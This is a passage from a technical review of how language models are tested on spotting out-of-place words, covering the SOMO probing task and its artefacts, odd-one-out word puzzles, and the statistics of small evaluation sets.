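The convolutional network is a partial exception. Training raised its score by up to 12 points, but its best versions only matched the untrained BiLSTM. Ten of the networks scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of 10,000 sentences. Their training had little in common, so they probably all relied on the same cue, which gives the right answer for about 73% of the sentences.

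Max pooling would make a single unusual word easier to find than averaging does. Suppose the vectors for five words have the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 in one dimension (invented figures), and replacing the last word changes its value to 0.9. The average rises only from 0.16 to 0.3, but the maximum rises from 0.2 to 0.9.

A probe might identify replaced words in SOMO even if the network does not represent their clash with the context. The researchers matched the frequency of word pairs, but this does not fully control for the words themselves. If replacements tended to be rarer than the originals, for example, a probe might detect this from the ready-made word vectors, even for words it had never seen. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by giving a probe the vector of the replacement or original word alone. If the probe still beat chance, SOMO would partly measure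 which words the researchers inserted, not whether they fit.

### Scores that do not add up

A simple classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains scored 38.0% on 10,000 sentences, too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance. The words therefore carry some information about which sentences were altered, and reversing the classifier's answers would give 62% accuracy. A similar classifier that also used word pairs scored 39.9%. Conneau and colleagues take this as confirmation that pairs do not give the replacements away, but this score is also far enough below 50% to show that the classifier's input carries some information.

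The likely cause is the rule that training and test sentences must not share replacement words. Suppose "spoonful" is a replacement in training and "onion" is one in the test. The classifier learns that "spoonful" often signals an altered sentence, but in the test the word appears only where an author wrote it. In training, "onion" appears only where an author wrote it, so the classifier learns to associate it with unaltered sentences, which is often wrong in the test.

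A probe on a neural network can make the same mistake if the sentence vector preserves individual words. The errors it makes by relying on memorised words could then offset some real ability to detect out-of-place words. A score near 50% on SOMO is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks information about whether a word fits.

The human score has a different problem. The workers judged whether sentences were acceptable, while the label records whether someone had altered them. They accepted 62% of the sentences, although only 48% were unaltered. If these are the sentences behind the 81.2% accuracy, we can work out how often they made each kind of error. Let *m* be the share of all sentences that were altered but accepted, and *f* the share that were unaltered but rejected:

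*m* − *f* = 62% − 48% = 14%

*m* + *f* = 100% − 81.2% = 18.8%

This makes *m* 16.4% and *f* 2.4%. People accepted nearly a third of the altered sentences but rejected only 5% of the unaltered ones. Conneau and colleagues briefly compared errors and found the human errors perfectly justified. Many of the accepted altered sentences probably did read normally, like the one about the onion. If all of them did, a system that detected only real oddness could not score above about 84%.

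The 81.2% is a useful reference point, but a probe could score higher because it learns from 100,000 labelled examples and may pick up traces of the replacement process that no reader would notice. Something similar happened on the researchers' grammar tasks, whose labels came from an automatic parser. A network trained to imitate that parser beat the human score on most of them, apparently by reproducing the parser's mistakes.

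The untrained BiLSTM's figures are also hard to reconcile. In the comparison with people that included the "reunite" sentence, it classified 83% of the sentences as altered, when 52% were. It must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 31% of the sentences, so its accuracy was at most 69%. It scored 73.3% on the full test, and a sample of 1,000 sentences would rarely differ that much by chance. The researchers may have used a different probe for the comparison, or a smaller sample.

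Scores on SOMO evidently depend a good deal on the set-up, which is another reason for caution. Perone and colleagues tested 11 ways of producing sentence vectors, and none scored above 59.2%. One of them, InferSent, a BiLSTM with max pooling trained on natural language inference, scored 55.8%, while Conneau and colleagues' network of the same kind scored 62.1%. Some of the difference might be because Conneau and colleagues tuned their probes, while Perone and colleagues used one fixed probe for every network. Perone and colleagues did not test an untrained BiLSTM, so their results do not directly contradict the 73.3%.

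### What transformers score

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran SOMO on all 12 layers of the smaller BERT. Their probe used the vector of BERT's sentence marker. They also tested an untrained copy of BERT, whose scores can be calculated from the differences they report.

| Layer | Trained BERT | Untrained BERT | Trained BERT, rescaled |
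|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 49.9% | 19% |
| 6 | 60.7% | 50.5% | 34% |
| 9 | 63.4% | 50.0% | 43% |
| 12 | 65.2% | 49.9% | 49% |

The untrained copy of BERT stayed at chance throughout, so BERT's score must come from what it learned. This is much better evidence of learning than the BiLSTM results. However, the baselines are not equivalent, because the untrained BiLSTM had ready-made word vectors, while the untrained BERT's were random.

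SOMO was also the only one of the study's ten tasks on which BERT did best at its last layer. Detecting an out-of-place word may depend on much the same processing as predicting a missing one, and BERT completes that processing at the end of the network.

BERT's best score is still 8 points below the untrained BiLSTM's. A random network is very unlikely to understand these sentences better than BERT, so the gap probably has another cause. Max pooling may reveal a cue that BERT's marker does not capture, or the two studies' probes may differ in some important way. Applying max pooling to BERT's own word vectors, trained and untrained, would help explain the gap.

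Researchers have since used SOMO on larger models, mostly to compare layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, tested five left-to-right models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama 3 8B. They trained MLP probes on each layer's vector for the last token. Accuracy generally rose through the early layers, neared its maximum in the middle of the network and then changed little.

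This levelling off coincided with a peak in "intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. The researchers argue that the models complete their first full analysis of a sentence at this stage. They plotted the SOMO accuracies but did not tabulate them, so it is hard to tell exactly where these models fall between chance and human accuracy.

Their shuffled-label control does not show that the information was in the models rather than in the probes. They drew that conclusion because the probes fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, but shuffling the labels of individual sentences guarantees that result, however powerful the probe. Untrained copies of the models would have been a better comparison, especially on a task where a random network had scored 73%.

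In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) ran SOMO on six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Probes detected altered sentences best near the layers that best predicted people's brain activity as they listened to stories. In Pythia 6.9B, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 13 of 32, and the best layers for predicting two types of brain recording were 14 and 11.

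Using linear probes offers only limited reassurance on this task, because a linear probe also scored 73.0% on the untrained BiLSTM. As in the earlier study, the SOMO accuracies appear only as curves. The link with brain activity suggests that the middle layers contain rich information about language in general, but it does not show that they encode whether a word fits.

### The model's own probabilities

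All of these scores come from trained probes. The probability the model itself assigns to the replacement word measures more directly whether it detects that the word doesn't fit. With BERT, researchers can hide the word and compare the probabilities of "cork" and "onion" in its place.

A left-to-right model needs a slightly different method, because the evidence against a word may come after it. The log probability of a whole sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

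log *P*(sentence) = Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

The original and altered sentences are identical up to the replaced word, so subtracting one total log probability from the other leaves only the differences at that word and the words after it. In a made-up example, a model gives "cork" a probability of 2% and "onion" 1% after "He pulled out the large round", and the rest of the sentence is 50 times as likely after "cork" as after "onion". The original sentence, with "cork", is then 100 times as likely as the altered one. Comparing the probabilities of only "cork" and "onion" would miss most of this difference, which comes from the later words.

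This measure does not require a classifier, which could learn traces of the replacement process from labelled examples. It is also graded, so a model can assign "onion" a somewhat lower probability than "cork" without classifying the sentence as altered. Because the two versions form a minimal pair, the test needs no threshold for how odd a sentence must be to count as odd. SOMO lacks this advantage because each sentence appears in only one version.

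However, a model may give the original sentence a higher probability simply because it contains a more common word. A low probability also does not always mean that a word is strange, because many sensible words may share the probability, as they do after "A robin is not a". *Oddballness* (Gralinski, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2025) proposes a measure of how strange a word is given the model's predictions, not just how unlikely it is. Without training on labelled examples, this measure detected grammatical errors better than low probability alone did, but grammatical errors are easier to define than words that fit badly.

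A preference for the original sentence also does not show that a model encodes that something is wrong with the altered one. *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings* (Wu and Ettinger, 2021) makes this distinction for grammatical errors, and it helps in interpreting a failure on SOMO. If a model gives "cork" a much higher probability than "onion" but a probe cannot detect that the onion sentence is altered, the model distinguishes the two words, and the failure comes from the vector the researchers probed or from the probe.

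### From replaced words to other errors

If a probe trained on SOMO learns only traces of the replacement process, it should be useless for detecting other kinds of error. Wu and Ettinger tested this with four changes to sentences such as "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike". Three only reorder the words, and the fourth changes a verb ending. For each change, they compared probes trained to detect it with probes trained on something else, including SOMO and two other tasks by Conneau and colleagues, in which neighbouring words or whole clauses are swapped.

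The table shows results for a larger BERT and for GenSen, an older recurrent network. For the "other errors" columns, the researchers trained the probe on all three of Conneau and colleagues' tasks together.

| Error in the test | BERT, same error | BERT, other errors | GenSen, same error | GenSen, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a scarf yellow" | 83.5% | 69.9% | 80.1% | 58.5% |
| "a bike rides" for "rides a bike" | 93.6% | 73.7% | 87.8% | 58.9% |
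| "A bike […] rides a man" | 81.2% | 69.3% | 62.3% | 50.5% |
| "A man […] ride a bike" | 87.5% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 50.8% |

The probes on BERT generalized to all four errors, though with clearly lower accuracy. The probes on GenSen generalized only slightly to the first two errors and not at all to the other two. GenSen's probe did no better than chance at detecting a swapped subject and object, the error most relevant to SOMO because detecting it also requires knowing what makes sense.

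The probes in this table were trained on SOMO together with other tasks, and one of those, detecting swapped neighbouring words, resembles the first two errors. But the researchers also trained probes on one task at a time. Probes on BERT and RoBERTa beat chance on all four errors whichever task they were trained on, including SOMO, while probes on the other networks mostly stayed near chance. An artefact in SOMO's choice of replacement words could hardly explain this, because the new errors involve no replacement words. So at least part of what a SOMO probe detects in BERT seems to be a general sign that something is wrong with the sentence.

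Wu and Ettinger found further support for this when they applied the probes trained on the three reordering errors to 10,000 unaltered sentences. On BERT, each probe wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 4.9% of them. Two or more probes flagged 28.6% of the sentences that at least one flagged, compared with the roughly 4% expected if the probes had erred independently. The sentences that all three flagged were often convoluted or incomplete. One example, from the same experiment on RoBERTa, is "And kidnappers with God only knew what agenda".

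Wu and Ettinger acknowledge that the shared signal may simply be that these sentences are improbable. This is a concern for grammatical errors, because a grammatical sentence can also be improbable. It matters less for SOMO, where detecting an out-of-place word is close to detecting a word that is improbable in its context.

Some of the difficulty may also arise because transformers encode a sentence's topic more readily than its other properties. In *Topic Aware Probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) sorted sentences by topic, trained probes on one topic and tested them on others. If accuracy falls on a new topic, the probe was relying on words that tend to occur together. BERT and RoBERTa tended to do worse on probing tasks where topic was little help.

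This may apply to SOMO because altered sentences can be about anything, so knowing that a sentence is about wine doesn't help to tell whether someone has changed it. The probe has to detect whether one word clashes with the rest, which is harder to do from a vector that mainly summarises the sentence's topic.

### Does SOMO measure understanding?

The best score in Conneau and colleagues' study was 73.6%, well below the 81.2% that people achieved. Whatever cue the networks relied on, a model with a better grasp of meaning could still score higher on SOMO.

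Across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors, those that did better on SOMO also tended to do better on SICK-E, a natural language inference task that seems to require understanding. SOMO scores had no such link with SICK-R, where the task is to rate how closely two sentences are related. Conneau and colleagues see this as a sign that SOMO reflects deeper analysis, since inference requires more than a sense of similarity.

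However, the choice of pooling could produce much of that correlation. Among the BiLSTMs, max pooling greatly improved SOMO scores and raised average accuracy on SICK-E from 76.9% to 79.7%. Among the BiLSTMs with max pooling, the one with the lowest SOMO score (62.1%) had the highest SICK-E score (84.5%). That network had been trained on inference, so its high SICK-E score is unsurprising, but it shows that a network can do well on SICK-E without doing well on SOMO.

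SICK-E may not be a very good measure of understanding either. Conneau and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lai and Hockenmaier, which found that just checking for negation words gives good accuracy on it.

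## Picking the odd one out of a set of words

The other kind of odd-one-out test uses a set of words, such as salmon, trout, heron and cod, instead of a sentence. Researchers either compare a model's vectors for the words and pick the word least similar to the others, or ask the model which word doesn't belong.

The first method usually uses cosine similarity. The table gives invented similarities between the four words and each word's average similarity to the other three.

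| | salmon | trout | heron | cod | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmon | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| trout | 0.8 | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| heron | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| cod | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |

Heron has the lowest average, so it is the odd one out. But cod is also a reasonable answer, because you can find the other three in or beside rivers, while cod live in the sea. Suppose the vectors came from text about rivers, which made heron's similarity to salmon and to trout 0.4 higher. Heron's average would rise to 0.57, and cod, still at 0.5, would become the odd one out. If the answer key said heron, the model would get the item wrong even though it had found a real grouping.

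### Puzzles for word vectors

The first tests of this kind were for systems such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn one fixed vector for each word. *Find the word that does not belong* (Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2016) used eight topics, each with eight members and eight outliers. Adding each outlier in turn to its topic's members gave 64 sets of nine words. For big cats, the outliers ranged from "dog" to "car". People found the outlier 98.4% of the time, and 100% of the time when they had three minutes to use the web. The vectors scored between 40.6% and 73.4%, compared with 11% for guessing.

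Some errors occurred because words that often appear together get similar vectors even when they name different kinds of thing. The vectors grouped "Bundesliga" with European football teams and "software" with IT companies. Other errors came from ambiguous members, such as the car maker Smart. All eight sets on a topic share the same members, so one badly placed word can cause up to eight errors. The 64 sets are therefore less informative than 64 independent ones would be.

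*Spot the Odd Man Out* (Stanovsky and Hopkins, 2018) introduced a much larger collection of five-word puzzles. A trained team wrote 404 from the categories of a card game, half with common words and half with proper names. Native speakers answered 95.3% correctly on average on 100 of the common-word puzzles. The researchers also generated almost 500,000 puzzles around words with two meanings, such as "bat", and gave 1,000 of these to three people each. For the test, they kept only the 843 puzzles where the majority chose the intended answer.

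The table shows results for word2vec and for a method based on ELMo, which computes a different vector for a word in each sentence where it appears. The researchers sorted ELMo's vectors for each word into five clusters and treated each cluster as a separate meaning. They counted a puzzle as not attempted if it contained a word without a vector.

| Vectors | Puzzles | Right | Not attempted | Right when attempted |
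|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Common words | 61.9% | 12.9% | 71% |
| word2vec | Proper names | 40.1% | 45.0% | 73% |
| word2vec | Two meanings | 46.3% | 24.9% | 62% |
| ELMo clusters | Common words | 76.7% | 9.4% | 85% |
| ELMo clusters | Proper names | 42.6% | 39.6% | 71% |
| ELMo clusters | Two meanings | 55.5% | 25.6% | 75% |

Word2vec scored much lower on proper names than on common words, but its accuracy on the puzzles it attempted was about the same for both. The lower score therefore seems to come from words missing from its vocabulary rather than difficulty comparing the names.

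Word2vec also failed on words with two meanings. In a puzzle about cocktails, it picked "screwdriver" as the odd one out instead of "chicken". Stanovsky and Hopkins replaced "screwdriver" in turn with five cocktails whose names have no other common meaning, such as "mojito", and word2vec got all five puzzles right. With five ambiguous names, such as "zombie", it got four wrong. This is good evidence of a representation gap, because word2vec has only one vector for "screwdriver", which mostly reflects the tool. ELMo's results also fit this explanation, since it did worse than word2vec with one cluster per word but better with five.

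Word2vec did well when the odd word belonged to a different category, scoring 90.8% on 500 puzzles such as four vehicles and a flower. When the group shared only a colour, as taxis, canaries and lemons do, it was right on just 30% of the puzzles it attempted, compared with 20% for guessing. Its vectors may contain little information about colour, or cosine similarity may give that information too little weight. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the first explanation. It compared how people and models represent about 4,442 words, and found that models trained only on text did poorly on features related to the senses and movement.

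How researchers build the puzzles can also favour some word vectors over others. *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) describes 1,000 groups of four words, which the author chose using word vectors from a test corpus. Small word2vec models trained on specialised text beat a large biomedical one on these puzzles. The author acknowledges that this method could have favoured the specialised models, and that choosing words at random may have made some groups confusing.

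### Why newer models can have worse vectors

Odd-one-out puzzles provide no sentence, so transformers lack the context that should give their word vectors an advantage over word2vec's. A transformer may also split a word into several tokens. Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, gave BERT, GPT-2 and T5 each word alone or in a sentence like "My target word is accept". They averaged the last-layer vectors for the word's tokens, then chose the pair with the highest cosine similarity in each set of three, leaving the third word as the odd one out.

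On everyday sets, the older fixed vectors beat most of these transformers, but this doesn't show that word2vec represents word meanings better than BERT does. Song and colleagues point out that middle layers may represent word meanings better than the last layer, and that the sentences they used may have given the models too little context.

A further problem is that a transformer's vectors often crowd into a narrow cone, so that almost all words look similar. Suppose each vector has a part that all words share, with a length of 3, and a part of its own, with a length of 1, at right angles to the shared part. If the words' own parts have a cosine similarity of *s*, the similarity of the full vectors is:

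(9 + *s*) / 10

The similarities for the four animals, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, now range from 0.92 to 0.98. Heron is still the odd one out, but by a small margin. If the shared part is half as long for cod as for the others, cod's average falls to 0.88 and heron's to 0.90, so the answer changes to cod. This error is a test artefact, because the words' own parts are the same as before and removing the shared part would make heron the answer again.

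### Asking the model

Researchers can avoid the problems with cosine similarity by asking the model which word is the odd one out. BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests from 2022, includes a task of this type. But asking makes the task harder in one respect, because the model must compare the words itself, which the researchers' formula does when they use vectors. Four words form six pairs and nine words form 36, and the model has to find what most of the words share before it can tell which one lacks it. A model could therefore fail even if it represents every word well.

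Song and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 directly to pick the odd word out of each set of three, without letting Qwen3 reason first. GPT-4.1 did about as well as the fixed vectors on everyday sets, while the other two models did worse than the best fixed vectors.

The correct answer in this test is the pair that people chose most often, even when people disagreed. For "fear", "guest" and "price", 42.5% paired "fear" with "price", 30% paired "guest" with "price" and 27.5% paired "fear" with "guest", so 57.5% of people got this item wrong. A fairer test would compare how often the model and people choose each pair.

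The order of the words can also affect a model's answer. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an even simpler task, checking whether a word appears in a list of three or four. The researchers asked seven models from around 2024 more than 60 million questions. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "East" was not in a list of hearts, clubs and spades, but answered incorrectly when spades and clubs were swapped.

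The models rarely made such errors; their accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%. Most of them made more errors when the missing word was related to the list. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly accepted a missing word in 1.5% of cases when it belonged with the listed words, such as "diamonds" with the other suits, and in 0.6% when it came from a different set. The models presumably represented the difference between "diamonds" and "spades", so the errors more likely came from how they used the list. An odd-one-out test that shows each set in only one order could make this kind of error look like a lack of word knowledge.

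### Similarities behind millions of choices

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that models represent how objects relate to one another. The researchers compared models' odd-one-out choices with people's rather than scoring them against an answer key. They collected the models' choices for about 4.7 million sets of three, drawn from 1,854 objects, and used a similar number of choices from 12,340 people. GPT-3.5 read short descriptions of the objects, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs.

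The third object in a set affects which two belong together. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which used an earlier version of the human data, gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Collecting people's choices over many such sets shows which properties guide their decisions.

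Du and colleagues fitted a vector of non-negative numbers to each object so that the vectors predicted the choices. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the vectors for three objects, the predicted probability that the third is the odd one out is:

exp(*x*₁ · *x*₂) / [exp(*x*₁ · *x*₂) + exp(*x*₁ · *x*₃) + exp(*x*₂ · *x*₃)]

Fixed vectors can produce answers that depend on the set. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, food and drink, with tomato at (1, 0), milk at (1, 1), wine at (1, 2) and table at (0, 0). In the set of tomato, milk and table, the dot product of tomato and milk is 1 and the other two are 0, so table is the most likely odd one out, at 58%. If wine replaces table, the dot product of milk and wine is 3 and the other two are 1, so tomato is the most likely, at 79%.

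The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 in the human data. They tested how well these dimensions predicted new choices. They also estimated a ceiling on accuracy from how consistently the same model, or people, answered repeated questions. The last column rescales accuracy so that guessing (33.3%) is 0% and the ceiling is 100%.

| | Accuracy in predicting choices | Ceiling | Rescaled |
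|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 91% |

The models' choices were therefore far from random, although the dimensions captured people's choices more completely. The models' ceilings are surprisingly low, given that the researchers used a setting that should make a model give nearly the same answer every time.

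Most of the dimensions had a recognisable meaning, such as food, animals or vehicles. For GPT-3.5, 31 of the 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, and for Gemini, 42 did. Dimensions fitted to random representations had no clear meaning, so the fitting method alone did not create the meanings. When the researchers used the dimensions to sort 1,112 objects into 18 categories, accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with those from people. Guessing would give about 10%.

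These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models fail odd-one-out tests because they lack useful categories. But the study has limits besides the age of its models. The prompts gave GPT-3.5 definitions from sources such as WordNet, a dictionary database. A definition of "heron" is likely to mention that it is a bird, so some of the category information may have come from the prompt. The researchers also did not design the sets to be misleading, so the models' choices show which similarities they generally use, but not whether a misleading similarity would lead them to the wrong answer.

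The models also had real gaps. People sometimes chose by colour, and had separate dimensions for red, white and black. GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape. Gemini had some for shape but none for specific colours, even though it was given photographs.

Du and colleagues also compared asking a model to pick the odd one out with measuring its vectors, using every set of three from 48 objects. The table shows how closely the similarities from each method correlated with people's.

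| Model | Asking the model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.70 | 0.42 |

For Llama, the two methods matched people about equally well, but the correlation between them was only 0.55, so they were not measuring quite the same thing. The big difference for Qwen2-VL is less meaningful than it looks, because the researchers took its vectors only from the part that processes images, while its answers came from the whole model.

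### Misleading groups

A better test of whether a model can resist misleading similarities keeps the same categories and changes how they overlap. In *Connections*, a *New York Times* puzzle, players sort 16 words into four groups of four. Some words only seem to belong together. For example, "Sponge", "Bob", "Square" and "Pants" might each belong to a different group.

Guerra-Solano, Li and Li (2025), in *Think Globally, Group Locally*, tested models on the original games and on new games that combined groups from different original games. The new games lacked the overlaps that the puzzle's writers had planned. The scores below measure how closely a model's groups matched the correct ones, with 1 for a perfect match and partial credit for nearly correct groups.

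| Model | Original games | Reshuffled games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Aya 8B | 0.67 | 0.66 |

GPT-4 scored about 0.1 lower when the groups overlapped. It drew on the same knowledge of the groups in both versions, so much of the drop probably came from competition between the groups. The three smallest models did about equally well on both versions, perhaps because they had trouble recognising the groups at all. Even GPT-4 was well short of perfect on the reshuffled games, so misleading overlaps do not explain all its errors.

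Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, in *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE*, controlled the words more tightly. They gave Claude Haiku, a small model from 2024, two sets of words and asked it to combine or compare them, for instance by listing the words found in both. Sometimes each set contained a different category, such as mammals and vehicles. In the "deceptive" version, they swapped half the words between the sets, so each set contained both categories.

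Haiku's accuracy was 91.8% when each set had one category, 81.1% when the researchers chose the words at random and 71.9% when they swapped half the words between the sets. Accuracy fell most, from 91.1% to 50.1%, when Haiku had to list the words found in both sets. Haiku may have treated related words, such as "grandpa" and "gramps", as the same word. A lack of word knowledge cannot explain the drop after swapping, because the two sets together still contain the same words. Haiku made these errors even though it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

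GPT-4 and Claude Haiku are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so these scores don't indicate how often current models fail. The method is still useful because it can separate a model's knowledge of words from its ability to handle misleading relationships between them.

### When the signal for the task is weak

A model that knows the words but groups them wrongly may have only a weak representation of what the task requires. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this on simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. On the same set of words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at naming opposites varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt, even though its knowledge of the words could not have changed.

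The researchers used the logit lens on the instruction-tuned version of this model and found attention heads whose outputs described the task. When the model had to name an opposite, for example, these outputs corresponded to words like "opposite" and "reverse". Other heads retrieved the answer. On average, 73% of the task heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

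The task heads were less active when the model answered wrongly. The researchers took these heads' average activations from successful prompts, strengthened them and inserted them into prompts that had failed. This corrected some of the answers, and more of the retrieval heads favoured the right word. The model had therefore encoded those answers but failed to retrieve them. Similarly, in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's response to "not" was present but too weak.

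An ambiguous prompt could also divide the signal between two tasks. Yang and colleagues gave the model the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by "Bluesmobile", a car from a film. They wanted the maker, "Dodge", but the model answered "America". The prompt was ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. Prompts like this one made the heads for "maker" less active and the heads for "country" more active.

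Salmon, trout, heron and cod are ambiguous in a similar way, because the shared property could be "fish" or "found in rivers". A model could represent both properties and still give the unintended answer because the signal for "found in rivers" was stronger. This extrapolates from the study, whose main tasks involve recalling a fact about one word rather than comparing several. Interventions on the task heads also accounted for anywhere from 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

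## How to find the cause of a failed test

A model that picks cod as the odd one out of salmon, trout, heron and cod may have no usable category "fish". It may have the category but give more weight to "found in rivers", or it may have found a second good answer. Researchers can separate these cases with a series of checks, starting with the easiest. The order matters because a fault in the test items carries over into every later step. For example, a probe trained on badly labelled sentences will learn the bad labels.

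| Step | Informative result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the items to people | People agree with the answer key | Unclear items and several valid answers |
| 2. Score both versions of each pair, and every valid answer | "Not" nearly always moves the preference the right way | A model that ignores "not" |
| 3. Work out the uncertainty | The interval excludes chance | Luck |
| 4. Ask in another way | The score stays low | One awkward format as the cause |
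| 5. Put the facts in the text | The model now passes | A complete gap |
| 6. Train a probe, with controls | It works on the failed items, on new templates and in both polarities | A gap in the meaning of the phrase |
| 7. Intervene on what the probe found | Answers improve, and random changes do nothing | Information that the model encodes but never uses |

The last two steps require a model's activations, so outside researchers can't carry them out on commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

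### Checking the items and the scoring

People should see the same text as the model and answer in the same way. In a gap-filling test, for example, they should fill the gaps rather than rate finished sentences. The spread of their answers matters as much as the most popular answer. If 12 of 20 people choose heron and 8 choose cod, the item has two good answers. Twenty people are enough to spot such items but too few to measure agreement precisely. When 16 of 20 choose the keyed answer, the true share could be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

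A model may fail a test it wrote itself, because a sentence usually has other good endings besides the one its writer chose. GPT-3 wrote every sentence in a test by Shivagunde and colleagues about who did what to whom, but matched the answer key on only 24.6% of them.

Before scoring the negated items, researchers should check that the model reliably gets the underlying facts right. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) had BERT choose a category for each of 576 nouns from a list of nine. It was right in both the singular and the plural for only 36.6% of the nouns, so the rest are a poor basis for a negation test.

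The choice of answer words also affects the score. Zhou and colleagues rescored their prompts by comparing the average logit of several right answers with that of several wrong ones, instead of comparing one of each. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 4 to 8 points, depending on the model. In Qwen3 it rose from 55.7% to 64.0%, about as much as when they disabled late attention. So some of the apparent override in that model may come from the words they compared. Most of the problem remained, though, and Llama 3.1 still scored only 54.6%.

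### How many items are enough

BERT got none of Ettinger's 18 negated robin sentences right. The usual margin of error for a score *p* on *n* items is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

When *p* is 0, the margin is also 0, as if BERT could never get such a sentence right. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using this formula, which depends on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

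An exact interval avoids the problem. Its upper limit is the highest true accuracy at which 18 misses in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁸ = 0.025, so *p* = 18.5%

| Right answers | Score | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 18 | 0% | 0% to 18.5% |
| 9 of 18 | 50% | 26% to 74% |
| 18 of 18 | 100% | 81.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 43% to 57% |
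| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 47% to 53% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because exact intervals are often wider than necessary. For 0 of 18, both give an upper limit just under 18%, so the choice makes little difference here.

These intervals account only for chance variation among items of the same kind. BERT chose the right category for all 18 of Ettinger's nouns in the singular, which gives a lower limit of 81.5%, but it scored only 67.5% on the 576 nouns. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the new nouns were probably harder.

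The intervals also assume that the items are independent. If each fact appears in *m* wordings and the results for those wordings have a correlation of *r*, then *n* items are worth about:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If a test has 200 pairs made from 50 facts in four wordings each, and results for the same fact have a correlation of 0.5, the test is only as precise as one with 80 independent pairs. The margin of error around a score of 50% is then 11 points instead of 7.

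### Asking in another way

Researchers can measure the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two approaches on three Flan-T5 models from Google and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

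Hu and Levy found that reading a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. Prompts about grammar worked better when they showed both sentences of a minimal pair than when they showed one at a time. The less a task resembled plain word prediction, the less the prompted answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

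Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain such failures with an idea from child psychology. A young child may have the ability being tested but fail because the question is confusing. They call such extra difficulties task demands. To see whether these affect weaker models more, they tested 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on a harder and an easier version of four tasks. In the harder version of the number puzzles and trick problems, the model had to produce the answer, while in the easier version it only had to give the answer a higher probability than the alternatives. For word prediction and grammar, the harder version asked the model a question, while in the easier version the researchers read its probabilities.

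The demanding versions generally gave lower scores. The difference shrank significantly with model size in all four tasks except the trick problems, though the grammar result was only just significant ($p$ = 0.046). The same pattern appeared in the two tasks tracked during OLMo 7B's training, where the less demanding versions revealed its abilities earlier. So when a larger model passes a negation test that a smaller one fails, part of the reason may be that the larger model is better at taking the test.

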